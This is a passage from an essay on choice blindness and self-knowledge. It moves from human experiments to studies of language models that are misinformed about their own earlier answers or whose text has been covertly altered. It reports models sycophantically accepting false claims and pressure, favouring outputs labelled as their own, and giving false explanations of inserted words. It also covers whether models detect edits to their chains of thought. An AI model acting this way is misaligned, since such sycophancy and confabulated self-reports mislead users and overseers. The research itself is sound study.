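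Other philosophers think that we sometimes know our attitudes directly and sometimes infer them. Carruthers objects that nobody has given a principled account of when we do which. In the second choice blindness experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, participants were more likely to correct a rating if it was extreme or if they had felt confident about it. This suggests part of such an account, in which people may know their firm opinions directly and turn to outside evidence when they have only a weak one. But detection rates cannot separate this account from a purely inferential theory, on which strong opinions should also be easier to identify because they leave more evidence behind in memories, feelings and past arguments.

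A reply below Carruthers's essay raises a different problem. Suppose a student says to herself, "Fees should not go up." To treat this as evidence of what she believes, she needs some reason to think that such sentences usually match her beliefs. It is hard to see how she could have learned that without some other way of knowing what she believes. Its author adds that evidence of mistakes about our own thoughts doesn't show that we know them no better than we know other people's. The choice blindness experiments do not test that comparison, since nobody asked an observer to guess the participants' original opinions.

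Brain scans don't settle whether people use a special introspective mechanism to explain genuine choices. Vogel found no region that was more active when people explained genuine choices than when they explained swapped ones, and he argues that such a mechanism should have produced this difference. Its absence is weak evidence, because people might try to use the same mechanism in both cases and find nothing useful after a swap. Vogel also acknowledges that a strict self-perception theory predicts no difference at all, whereas some regions were more active after swaps.

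### Whether there is anything to know

The psychologist Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, goes further than Carruthers. He argues that people cannot find their beliefs and desires by looking inward because they have no stable ones, and that the mind improvises an answer whenever somebody asks. His main example is the card trick. If people found their reasons by looking inward, he argues, they would treat swapped and genuine choices very differently, because their real reasons for choosing one face would make no sense for the other.

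But people would treat the two cases differently only if they looked for the original reason and compared it with the face in front of them. The long interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that people often don't make this comparison, even when they could remember the face they chose.

Chater also draws conclusions about preferences from evidence about reasons, although the shoppers in the stocking study were wrong only about their reasons. Vogel describes an early study in which 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to different factors when judging shares. Their reported weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights calculated from their judgements. Other studies have found much better self-knowledge in such tasks, but even a correlation of zero would not show that the brokers had no opinion about which shares to buy. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know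 the processes behind their judgements, but accepted that people know a good deal about their own feelings and plans.

If people improvise every answer, it may also seem surprising that they give the same one a week later. Elsewhere, Chater compares people to judges, who decide each new case by consulting and reinterpreting earlier ones. Someone who has often objected to surveillance will have many precedents for objecting again. This would explain why their answers are stable, and it could explain why a false precedent has some effect. However, memories that reliably lead someone to oppose surveillance do much of what we expect an attitude to do. Chater's disagreement with people who believe in stored attitudes is then partly about what to call those memories.

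*Distinguishing Underlying, Inferred, and Expressed Preferences, Attitudes, and Beliefs*, a reply to this "flat" picture of the mind, proposes that the word "preference" covers underlying preferences, the preferences people infer that they have, and the ones they express. It accepts that people construct many of their attitudes to suit the situation, but denies that this is true of all of them. The distinction is useful here because a swap could change what the woman says about surveillance, and what she believes her opinion is, while leaving her underlying attitude much as it was. Her false answer would then be choice error. If the swap changed her underlying attitude too, the same answer would be choice change.

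Confabulation might even be a sign that people normally do know their reasons. Keeling, in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably. Contrary to the usual view, she thinks this is a reason to believe that we have a distinctive way of knowing why we hold them. Such an obligation would make little sense if nobody could meet it. But people could feel bound to give reasons because others demand them, whether or not they have any special access to those reasons, so the obligation alone doesn't establish that they have it.

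### The test of a real attitude

In their paper on the moral survey, Hall and colleagues describe a dilemma. It seems odd to call an attitude real if the person will defend its opposite a few minutes later. But if an attitude is real only when the person rejects its reversal, about half of the moral opinions tested would not count, because participants let about half of the reversals stand. Hall and colleagues find it hard to accept that half the Swedish population has no articulated attitudes about the most visible moral issues of the day.

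The alternative explanation, that the questionnaire failed to capture what people really thought, would also cast doubt on a great deal of other survey research, including, as Hall and colleagues note, some of their own. The questionnaire was fairly ordinary, and the undetected reversals moved answers by about half the length of the scale on average. Researchers routinely draw conclusions from much smaller differences, often on questions that people care about less.

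Noticing a swapped answer is not a reliable test of whether someone holds an attitude. People can fail it for reasons unrelated to their attitudes, such as forgetting which box they ticked, not checking, or trusting the form. In the experiment with the fake computer error, people who had seen the researcher struggle with the computer were much more likely to object to the next swap. Seeing that can hardly have made their preferences among the faces more real. People can also pass the test without having an attitude. Someone who ticks a box at random and remembers it will notice when the answer changes.

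Even if we accepted the test, the conclusion about half the population would not follow, because the figure of one half refers to opinions, not people. Only about a fifth of the participants accepted both of their reversals. The others who failed the test accepted one reversal but noticed the other.

The week-long study allows a rough estimate of how many of the accepted alterations could have replaced guesses. In the first experiment, 12% of the unaltered ratings crossed the midpoint within a week. If a guess is equally likely to fall on either side, half of all guesses should cross when people answer again, so 12 crossings in every hundred ratings would come from about 24 guesses. Participants accepted about 52 of every hundred altered ratings. Even if all 24 guesses were among them, more than half of the accepted ratings had replaced answers steadier than a guess. In the second experiment,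 17% crossed, and the same calculation puts that share at about a third.

This estimate is too favourable if people repeated a guess because they remembered it, or if they tend to agree with any proposal they read. The participants had also read the unaltered answers aloud to the experimenter, and half of them had given reasons, which may have made those answers more stable. The questionnaires repeated two other statements that nobody had discussed, and these would be a better comparison. Still, many people who accepted a reversed answer seem to have had some kind of opinion behind their original one.

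The experimenters altered the questionnaire answers after participants had given them, so participants' acceptance of the altered answers is weak evidence of whether their original answers were accurate. Similarly, Wu's swaps did not corrupt the labels that workers had already supplied. A poll can also measure a population's average opinion quite well even if many respondents could not defend their answers or recall them the next day. The results are a better reason to be careful with individual answers, because the same 7 on a nine-point scale may come from long conviction or from a few seconds' thought.

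Hall and colleagues accept neither side of the dilemma and suggest testing whether choice blindness helps predict when people will act on what they say. If people who accept a reversed answer about recycling also recycle less consistently than their original answers would suggest, the swap will have measured something about the attitude. They also propose measuring which differences matter to a person by finding the smallest change to an answer that the person notices. Both proposals treat the firmness of an attitude as a matter of degree, which seems more promising than dividing attitudes into real and unreal ones. But researchers would have to keep trust and attention constant, or they would partly be measuring those.

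### When it is reasonable to accept the record

Strandberg and colleagues reject the idea that their participants were irrational. They suggest that people update their beliefs about themselves when they get new evidence, and that a record of one's own answer is normally good evidence. The following example, also with invented numbers, extends the earlier calculation about a face that feels wrong. It covers what a person thinks, not only what they chose, and includes the effect of giving reasons.

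The woman reads that she supports surveillance, but she has a vague memory of opposing it. She thinks that vague memories like this are right 80% of the time, and that a form shows the right answer 99% of the time. Suppose she has no other reason to expect one answer over the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she really marked support is

(0.99 × 0.20) / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) ≈ 0.96

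So she should conclude that her memory is probably wrong. If she also thinks that her survey answers match her opinions 90% of the time, she should be about 87% sure that she supports surveillance. If she instead expected her memory of the answer to be right 99.9% of the time, the probability that the form is right would fall from 96% to 9%, and she should reject the form even though she trusts it as much as before.

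Then the experimenter asks for her reasons, and she quickly thinks of a good argument for surveillance. Suppose she believes she would find one 80% of the time if she supported surveillance and 40% if she opposed it. Her confidence that she supports it should then rise from 87% to about 93%. This is roughly how Strandberg and colleagues explain the larger shifts among people who gave reasons, since they treat the reasons as further evidence.

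This last step is the least reasonable one. The moral survey suggests that people can easily find arguments for the side they had just rejected. If the woman would be equally likely to think of a good argument whichever side she was on, finding one is no evidence of her opinion, and her confidence should stay at 87%. People who treat an argument they produced on request as a sign of what they believe overestimate its value as evidence. They may also find the argument persuasive, which would be an ordinary reason to change their minds.

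The example also leaves out that the woman could think about surveillance again. She doesn't need the form to decide whether the government should monitor e-mail. If she considers the question and finds that she objects, that is good evidence of her present opinion, whatever answer the form shows. Relying on the record is most reasonable when thinking again gives no clear answer, or when the question is about the past, such as which face she chose.

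Most participants probably did not weigh the evidence this carefully, and some may never have compared the form with their memory. That can be reasonable too, because forms rarely change by themselves and checking takes effort. Strandberg and colleagues ask why people should aim to hold attitudes so firmly that they would notice every swap. The experiments on trust suggest a drawback to this ideal, since people who had heard the laboratory criticised also rejected more of their genuine choices.

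The measured shifts were smaller than the illustration implies. Someone who was 99% sure the form was correct and had only a vague memory of their answer should adopt the false one almost completely, but when people accepted a false answer, their ratings moved only about halfway towards it on average. Strandberg and colleagues consider the match between their data and this kind of updating tentative, and have not tested a formal model.

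### Two standards for belief

We usually expect a belief to last for some time and to influence what a person later thinks and does. Neither standard depends on whether people recognise their own answers, so we can apply both to the original opinion and the swapped one.

The original opinions were fairly stable when nobody interfered with them. In the first experiment, ratings started an average of 23 mm from the midpoint, and unaltered ones moved back toward it by only about 2 mm in a week. If people had marked the line at random each time, and each side of the line was equally popular overall, the average would have moved back by the full 23 mm. A week is a short time for a political attitude, but Strandberg and colleagues also cite research by Sears and Funk in which people's party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades.

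An opinion can be stable when left alone and still be easy to change. Many of the altered ratings that participants accepted as their own during a single short conversation were still on the false side a week later. The original opinions behind these ratings were therefore less secure than the unaltered ratings alone would suggest.

The swapped opinions only partly met the same standard. More than half of the accepted ratings were back on their original side by the end of the week, and with faces the effect had disappeared after about two weeks. This is some evidence that accepting a swapped answer changed political opinions, at least for the people who kept the new answer, but the evidence is much weaker for faces. The shifts that faded are easier to explain as mistakes about a past answer or as brief changes in preference.

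The swapped opinions look more like beliefs when we consider how they affect reasoning. About half of the participants in the moral survey argued clearly for a position they had rejected minutes before, and some Swedish voters changed their voting intentions after a similar trick. Vogel describes unfinished work on whether a false preference also affects related ones. Someone who prefers face A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The researchers swapped choices so that people would seem to prefer C to A, making their preferences circular. In the preliminary results, people who adopted the false preference tended to change one of the others as well, which kept the order consistent. When a false preference created no such conflict, the others hardly changed. If this result holds up, people not only repeat a false preference but also adjust related ones to fit it.

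The original opinions had some influence too. They presumably led many people to correct the form, and they may have lowered the Argentine voters' confidence in the answers they let stand. But while people were defending a reversed answer, their original opinion seems to have had little effect on what they said. By this standard, the woman who argues for surveillance believes in it to some extent while she is arguing, whatever she thought before or will think next week.

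Researchers have mostly not tested whether either opinion influences what people do. The Swedish voters learned about the trick before they could vote, and in the week-long study people only filled in more questionnaires. Choosing a face again is an action of a kind, but it has no consequences. Researchers could test for influence on action by waiting a week and then, before revealing the trick, inviting participants to sign a petition or give part of their payment to a campaign on the issue.

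Researchers would also need to look at individuals, since the average shift does not show whether most people moved partway toward the other answer or split between the two. If most moved partway, they may have become unsure, and it would be misleading to ask which of the two opinions they really hold. If they split, choice change would be the correct explanation for some people, and choice error could be correct for others.

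## Language models told that they gave a different answer

Researchers can also tell a language model that it gave an answer it did not give. A model writes each reply from its context, all the text it can read at that moment, which in an ordinary conversation includes its own earlier replies. If a user misreports what the model said, the correct version is usually still there. People in choice blindness experiments rarely have an accurate record to check. The shoppers in Lund had no record of which jam they had picked, and the people in the park could reread their answers only after the statements had changed.

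Misattribution leaves the model's earlier answer unchanged and adds a false statement about it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) instead changes the record itself by covertly replacing words in the model's own answer, which is closer to the trick with the clipboard. A model that accepts a misattribution is more like someone who agrees that they chose the blonde woman while the photograph they really chose is still on the table, labelled "your choice".

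### Fifteen models as judges

Wu's paper on people who compare chatbot replies also tested fifteen language models, because developers could use models instead of people as judges. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all older or smaller than the strongest models now available.

Each model compared 200 pairs of replies, picked the better one in each pair and gave its reasons. The user's next message came in three versions. In the misattribution condition, the user calmly said "Great, so you preferred Response", followed by the letter of the reply the model had rejected. In the pressure condition, the user named the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. In the control condition, the user named the model's choice correctly and applied no pressure.

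Nine of the fifteen models accepted the misattribution at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Wu's human annotators missed 91% of their swaps, but they saw only the wrong reply, while the models could read what they had written. The difference therefore doesn't show that the models know their own judgements better.

Suppose a model says it picked reply A because reply B dodges the question, and the user then claims that the model preferred B. If the model goes along with this, it might praise B for its caution. These new reasons can't be the ones behind its choice, and readers can compare them with the original reasons in the transcript. It is less clear whether this counts as confabulation, which requires sincerity, because we can't tell from the text alone whether the model is sincere about anything.

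GPT-4o-mini, also one of the fifteen models tested, classified each reply as accepting or detecting the misattribution. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the replies again, the two agreed 95.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because most replies were rejections and two classifiers would often agree by chance. They disagreed on about 4% of replies, so an acceptance rate of 4.1% could be partly due to how the replies were classified, but a rate of 33% could not.

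### When only the choice remains

Wu repeated the test with the reasoning removed from the model's first reply, leaving only its choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The largest reported increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%.

The paper's summary describes the models' detection as "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring". It also says that removing the reasoning makes blindness rise from near zero to over 50%, but that result is for DeepSeek-R1, and eleven other models showed no significant rise.

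Wu used a strict significance threshold because there were fifteen comparisons, so the test may have missed some smaller rises. If each version had about 200 trials, a model that had accepted no misattributions before would have passed the threshold with about ten acceptances, or 5%. The test would therefore have detected a rise close to DeepSeek-R1's in the models that started near zero. A model that started at 33% would have had to reach about 48%, so the test could have missed a moderate rise there.

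The claim about text matching is harder to assess. Removing the reasons left the model's choice in the context, so a program that only matched text could have compared the letter in the model's answer with the letter in the user's message just as easily. Another possible explanation is that visible reasons make the model less likely to accept the misattribution, because it would have to contradict them. If it has only a letter to contradict, it can write a new argument for the other reply.

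It is also unclear what would count as genuine self-monitoring here. Someone who rereads their notes to check what they said is relying on text, and we would normally call that careful. A model could also judge the pair again. Wu ran the models at a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable, so a fresh judgement would usually have matched the first and given the model a second reason to object. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have used neither the text nor a fresh judgement about half the time. The long interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues suggested that people often skip this kind of check too.

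### Calm misattribution and sycophancy

The models mostly gave in under pressure, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4%. However, for the first two models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, a coding error had combined the pressure with a misattribution.

Wu treats the pressure condition as a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against its own earlier or better judgement, and the calm misattribution as a test of something else. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) counts a reply as factual sycophancy when, after pushback, the model accepts that the user was right and gives up its stated position. Calm misattribution does not fit this definition well, because the user has not disputed anything. However, *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that remember their users, treats going along with false claims about past conversations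 as sycophantic.

The two conditions also differ in what a good reply would be. The misattribution is false, and the model can detect this. In the pressure condition, the question is which of two replies is better, and people often disagree about these pairs, so a model that changes its verdict after hearing another opinion isn't necessarily making a mistake. But because the user in this experiment always favoured the reply the model had rejected, good or bad, a model that gives way nine times in ten is hardly judging the replies on their merits.

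So general firmness can't explain these models' low acceptance of misattributions. They seem much better at defending a fact about the conversation than a judgement. Wu's conditions change both the subject and the tone, so it would help to know how the models respond when a user insists on the false fact or mildly offers a different opinion.

Some of the accepted misattributions may be errors that the model could identify if asked. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models object to false statements less often when a user wants information than when the user asks them to verify the statement. Models also object less to a statement credited to a textbook than to one credited to a friend. A user who says "Great, so you preferred B" assumes the false claim is true and doesn't ask the model to check it. A researcher could test whether the model had lost track of its original choice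 by asking it to quote that choice immediately afterwards. A correct quotation would roughly correspond to covert detection in people, though the question itself might prompt the model to reread the earlier conversation.

### Whether it matters whose answer it is

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats an answer differently because it gave that answer itself. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. The model then received advice, supposedly from a second model, and gave a final answer. The researchers had made up the second model, its answer and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%.

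In half of the conditions, Gemma's first answer was visible when it made its final choice, and in the rest it was replaced with "xx". The replacement removed the answer from the model's input entirely, whereas experimenters cannot erase a person's memory of an answer. The researchers could also measure the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers, without asking it for a rating.

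Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. In another experiment, the prompt said that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, and whether Gemma could see that answer made almost no difference.

| First answer credited to | Changed when visible | Changed when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 13.1% | 32.5% |
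| Another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has an irrational bias towards its own answer. The evidence that this is a bias is quite good. When the advice was blank and the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly as high as it should have been. When the answer was shown, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city.

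The evidence for ownership as the cause is weaker, because the prompt that credited the answer to another model also listed that model's accuracy as unknown. Gemma may have ignored the answer for that reason. A better comparison would credit the answer to another model with the same accuracy as Gemma.

Simple copying does not explain the result either. In a further test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do without error. The researchers then replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was reading the question again. But it let an obviously wrong answer stand about a quarter of the time, averaged over all the kinds of advice it received.

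Gemma also gave far too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is confident in its answer with probability *c*, and an adviser who is right with probability *a* picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model's answer is correct becomes

*c*(1 − *a*) / (*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the answer still has a 63% chance of being right, so the model should keep it. The model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser had 70% accuracy, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. When the adviser was no better than a coin toss, this threshold was still 77%.

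These two errors partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, the model's confidence was 30 points too low if its first answer was hidden and 9 points too high if it was visible. The errors also make Wu's results less puzzling. A model can tend to keep an answer it sees it gave earlier, yet still give it up when someone disagrees. The disagreement need not be rude or insistent, since the advice here was a single letter with a stated accuracy.

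Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them, by 15 to 25 percentage points on average. GPT-4o was so sensitive to contrary advice that seeing its own answer made little difference. It switched 83.8% of the time with the answer visible and 87.9% with it hidden. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from research on people and reports that models can favour their earlier choices.

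### Newer models

The models that Kumaran and colleagues used are now well out of date. In experiments from 2026, later models still gave more weight to an answer or argument when it seemed to be their own, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the questions normally. If it got one right, it read its argument for a wrong option and answered again. The prompt either gave no source for the argument or said that the model had produced it "in a separate earlier session when you were asked the same question". The second version was misleading because it left out that the researchers had told the model to argue for that option.

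On average, models abandoned their correct answer 48.7% of the time without the note and 55.7% with it.

| Model | No source given | Credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The note increased switching in every model, though by less than a point in two of them. Llama 3.1 8B was already switching at close to the maximum rate. Within the Qwen family, the effect shrank from 18.7 points to 2.9 as the models got larger, but the note still increased GPT-5.1's switching by 7 points, so the effect may not disappear in better models.

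Unlike Wu's models, these could not check the claim, because the earlier session was not in their context, so it was reasonable for them to accept it. Some of the extra switching may have been reasonable too. A model told that it answered the same question differently before has reason to be less sure of its current answer, as a person would. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not include a version that credited the argument to another named source, so we can't tell whether the models responded to the argument being attributed to them or to its being attributed to any source.

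The rate at which models switched also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, averaged over all conditions. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that this is because a mathematical answer can be checked, while it is easy to argue plausibly for several positions in ethics. Wu's task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, is probably closer to ethics in this respect.

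Even when a prompt doesn't state whose answer it is, the answer's place in the conversation can affect a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answers when they appeared as the model's turn and when they appeared as the user's. Across six open-weight models, confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer appeared as the model's, whether or not it was right. Presenting a model's own answer as if the user had written it made the confidence ratings more accurate.

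The test with the most recent models is in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made thirty selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. They then rated these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Since every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, none could recognise its own selections by their style.

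Chae and colleagues paired each model's own selections with selections by others that the model had rated about equally without labels. The model then rated them all again, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes "another language model". Each label was true half the time.

Models rated selections 0.43 points higher when the selections were labelled as their own than when they were credited to another model. Whether the label was true made no detectable difference. Selections labelled as the model's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. All ten models showed a gap in this direction, but they differed in which scores they changed. Compared with its unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own and did not change the others. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections credited to another model, and Gemini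 3.1 Pro did both.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the models rated the ones labelled as their own higher for novelty and excitement but slightly lower for feasibility, so the effect is not simply self-flattery. The ratings may reflect expectations about the models' own proposals, or about language models' proposals in general.

Of these experiments, this is the closest to the one in which people came to like a face because they thought they had chosen it. But those participants gave their final ratings later, without being told which face they had picked. The models had the label available while they rated, so their scores show the label's immediate effect, not whether a false choice affects later choices.

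## Language models whose own text has been altered

Wu left the models' real answers in the conversation, but researchers can also replace them. They usually do this with a prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the model's reply as if the model had produced it. The conversation then contains only the inserted answer, and the model continues from it or answers questions about it.

### What a model can check the text against

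Someone who reads a reversed answer on a form may still remember the original. A language model has less evidence that its text was altered, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and its internal state at any point depends only on the text so far.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with a guessing game. The models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. Every run was identical up to that question, so the differing answers could not have come from choices made earlier in each run. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also let random sampling pick an option and left the pick in the text.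 The models' later preferences matched the pick about 99% of the time, and their explanations followed it too.

Any model can detect inserted text only if it was unlikely to write that text itself. Suppose a model would answer "tea" six times in ten and "coffee" the other four. If a researcher inserts "coffee", the model is in exactly the state it would have been in after writing "coffee" itself, so it can't detect the change. By contrast, a person who chose tea, even by a narrow margin, may remember choosing it.

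The model keeps some trace of what it was inclined to say. For each token it reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which it can use when writing later tokens. The activations for a question may already point towards an answer, and the model could compare that answer with the inserted one.

### Planting a word in the model's earlier activity

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models disown a reply they didn't write. Nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, were asked what word a sentence brought to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word as the model's reply, such as "bread" after an unrelated sentence, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

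Lindsey then added a pattern for the same word to the model's activations for the sentence, leaving the text unchanged. To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word significantly less often, provided Lindsey added the pattern slightly over halfway through the network's layers. The model also explained why the word had come to mind, in one case plausibly and with confidence. In the "bread" case, it started to explain and then backed away from the explanation as too strange, which Lindsey still counted as accepting the word.

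Lindsey planted an unrelated word as a control and found that the drop depended on the planted word matching the inserted one. Planting the matching word after the reply, in the question about whether it was an accident, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other models showed smaller ones.

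Lindsey concludes that some models consult their earlier intentions to decide whether an answer was theirs. The controls make general confusion an unlikely explanation. Whether the planted pattern acted as an intention is less clear, because the activations for a sentence also carry the model's understanding of it. Adding "bread" may have made the model interpret the sentence as partly about bread. A model that ignored its earlier inclination and worked out again which word the sentence suggested would then also arrive at "bread". Lindsey treats these two possibilities as the ends of a spectrum.

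### Replication and criticism

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They used eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food") and the other named it ("Describe haggis"). The model answered and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. For five of the eight topics, it reliably detected a short prefill such as "Haggis is" after the open prompt, with a 56% to 99% probability of reporting it.

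The researchers then replaced what the model had stored about the open prompt with what it would have stored for the haggis prompt. The probability of reporting a prefill fell to 16% for one topic and below 1% for the other four. The reverse procedure made the model deny writing answers it had written. This worked for all eight topics, though the replacement sometimes had to begin at a particular point. Replacing the stored material just before the verdict was enough, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on the answer.

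This is good evidence that the model compares its answer with something it stored while reading the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the model stored an intention, because replacing everything stored about a prompt is much like changing the question. If a request to describe haggis is followed by an answer about pizza, the model could disown the answer because it doesn't fit the request, regardless of what it had planned to say.

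Most criticism has been about another experiment in Lindsey's paper, in which models had to say whether they detected a "thought" injected into their activations. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Injections made the model more inclined to say that it detected an injected thought, but they made it equally more inclined to say that humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

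A blog post, *Introspection or Entropy*, reports a similar result for 14 open-weight models on average, although individual models differed widely in both directions. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected concepts to a mechanism that emerges in the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Hahami and colleagues also found some sensitivity that a general leaning towards "yes" can't explain. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the small Llama was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance.

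The prefill experiment is less open to this criticism because injecting an unrelated word did not work as well as injecting the matching one. If any injection made the model more likely to agree that it had meant the prefilled word, both should have worked equally well.

### Reversed preferences

Because a random word is easy to disown, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer to a swapped choice by inserting sensible answers. They started with 1,527 everyday questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings, so they knew the model would rarely give the opposite answer.

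They then inserted text in favour of the opposite answer. This was either reasoning before the answer, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer. The researchers recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference, and afterwards asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never disowned text it had really written. Going back to its usual preference was a partly separate matter. The published rates for inserted reasoning imply roughly this breakdown:

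| Claude Opus 4.5, inserted reasoning | Returned to its usual preference | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Disowned the text when asked | 24% | 11% |
| Accepted the text as its own | 25% | 40% |

The 25% resemble the pension savers who accepted the wrong fund and gave their reasons for the right one. The 11% look like covert detection, but the question itself may have prompted the model to check, as the results from Llama 3.1 70B suggest. Similarly, when people identify a swapped photograph only after hearing about the trick, researchers have difficulty telling whether they had noticed the swap earlier.

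Disowning the inserted text and returning to the usual answer also seem to have different causes. When another model had reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models disowned it much more often, but were not consistently more likely to return to their usual answer. Whether they returned depended mostly on whether the inserted text contradicted their preference. A model can therefore return to its usual answer because it still favours that answer, without showing any sign that it recognises the text as not its own.

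Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. With the most helpful prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models that someone might have altered their text increased both detection and false alarms, much as hearing a laboratory criticised made people reject more of their genuine choices. When models only had to continue a conversation in which one of their replies had been replaced, they almost never mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

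A model's denial that it wrote something is also not always a sign of recognition. In longer records of coding work, Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the work, including most of its own successful attempts. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, the software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its verdict.

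Models have even more trouble detecting edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed four open-weight models reasoning, half of which had been altered. Models warned about possible edits did only modestly better than chance, and often not reliably so, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they were at chance. They were no better at detecting edits to their own reasoning than to another model's. When told that a single step had changed, they could often identify an irrelevant step that had been added (43% to 90% of the time on one set of questions), but hardly ever a step that had been removed or reworded.

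### Replacing every "the"

For the *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Alberto Cetoli changed models' text while they were writing and watched for a reaction, because asking a model whether someone has altered its text gives it a reason to look. Nineteen open-weight models answered 100 simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Each model answered every question with 100 different objects as replacements, and also with the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for a false memory that many people share. Three of the nineteen models also judged all the replies by majority vote.

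Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on the odd word. Between 62% and 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word, though 12% to 48% still contained the right answer. Under 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted. The phrase "Mandela effect", a possible hint, raised the share of incoherent replies more than the share that remarked on the phrase.

The share of remarks on the odd word is a better comparison with concurrent detection in people than the 0.1%, because people who catch a reversed survey answer rarely suspect tampering either. They usually say that they must have misread the question. The program also made the substitution hard to report, because it often replaced "the" again when a model tried to name the missing word. One model wrote that "lantern is replaced with lantern".

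Some models explained the odd word as a joke or a mistake. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful when it put "scarf" in its answer. Qwen2.5 72B apologised for "rowboat", said what it had meant to write, and added "My mistake!" A smaller Qwen model blamed a typo in the user's question. These explanations are false because the program inserted the words. They are still reasonable guesses, since an odd word in one's own writing is nearly always a slip or a joke, and a model has little reason to expect that a program is changing its words.

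### Surprise that goes unreported

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is how improbable a model found a piece of text. For a token *x*, it is

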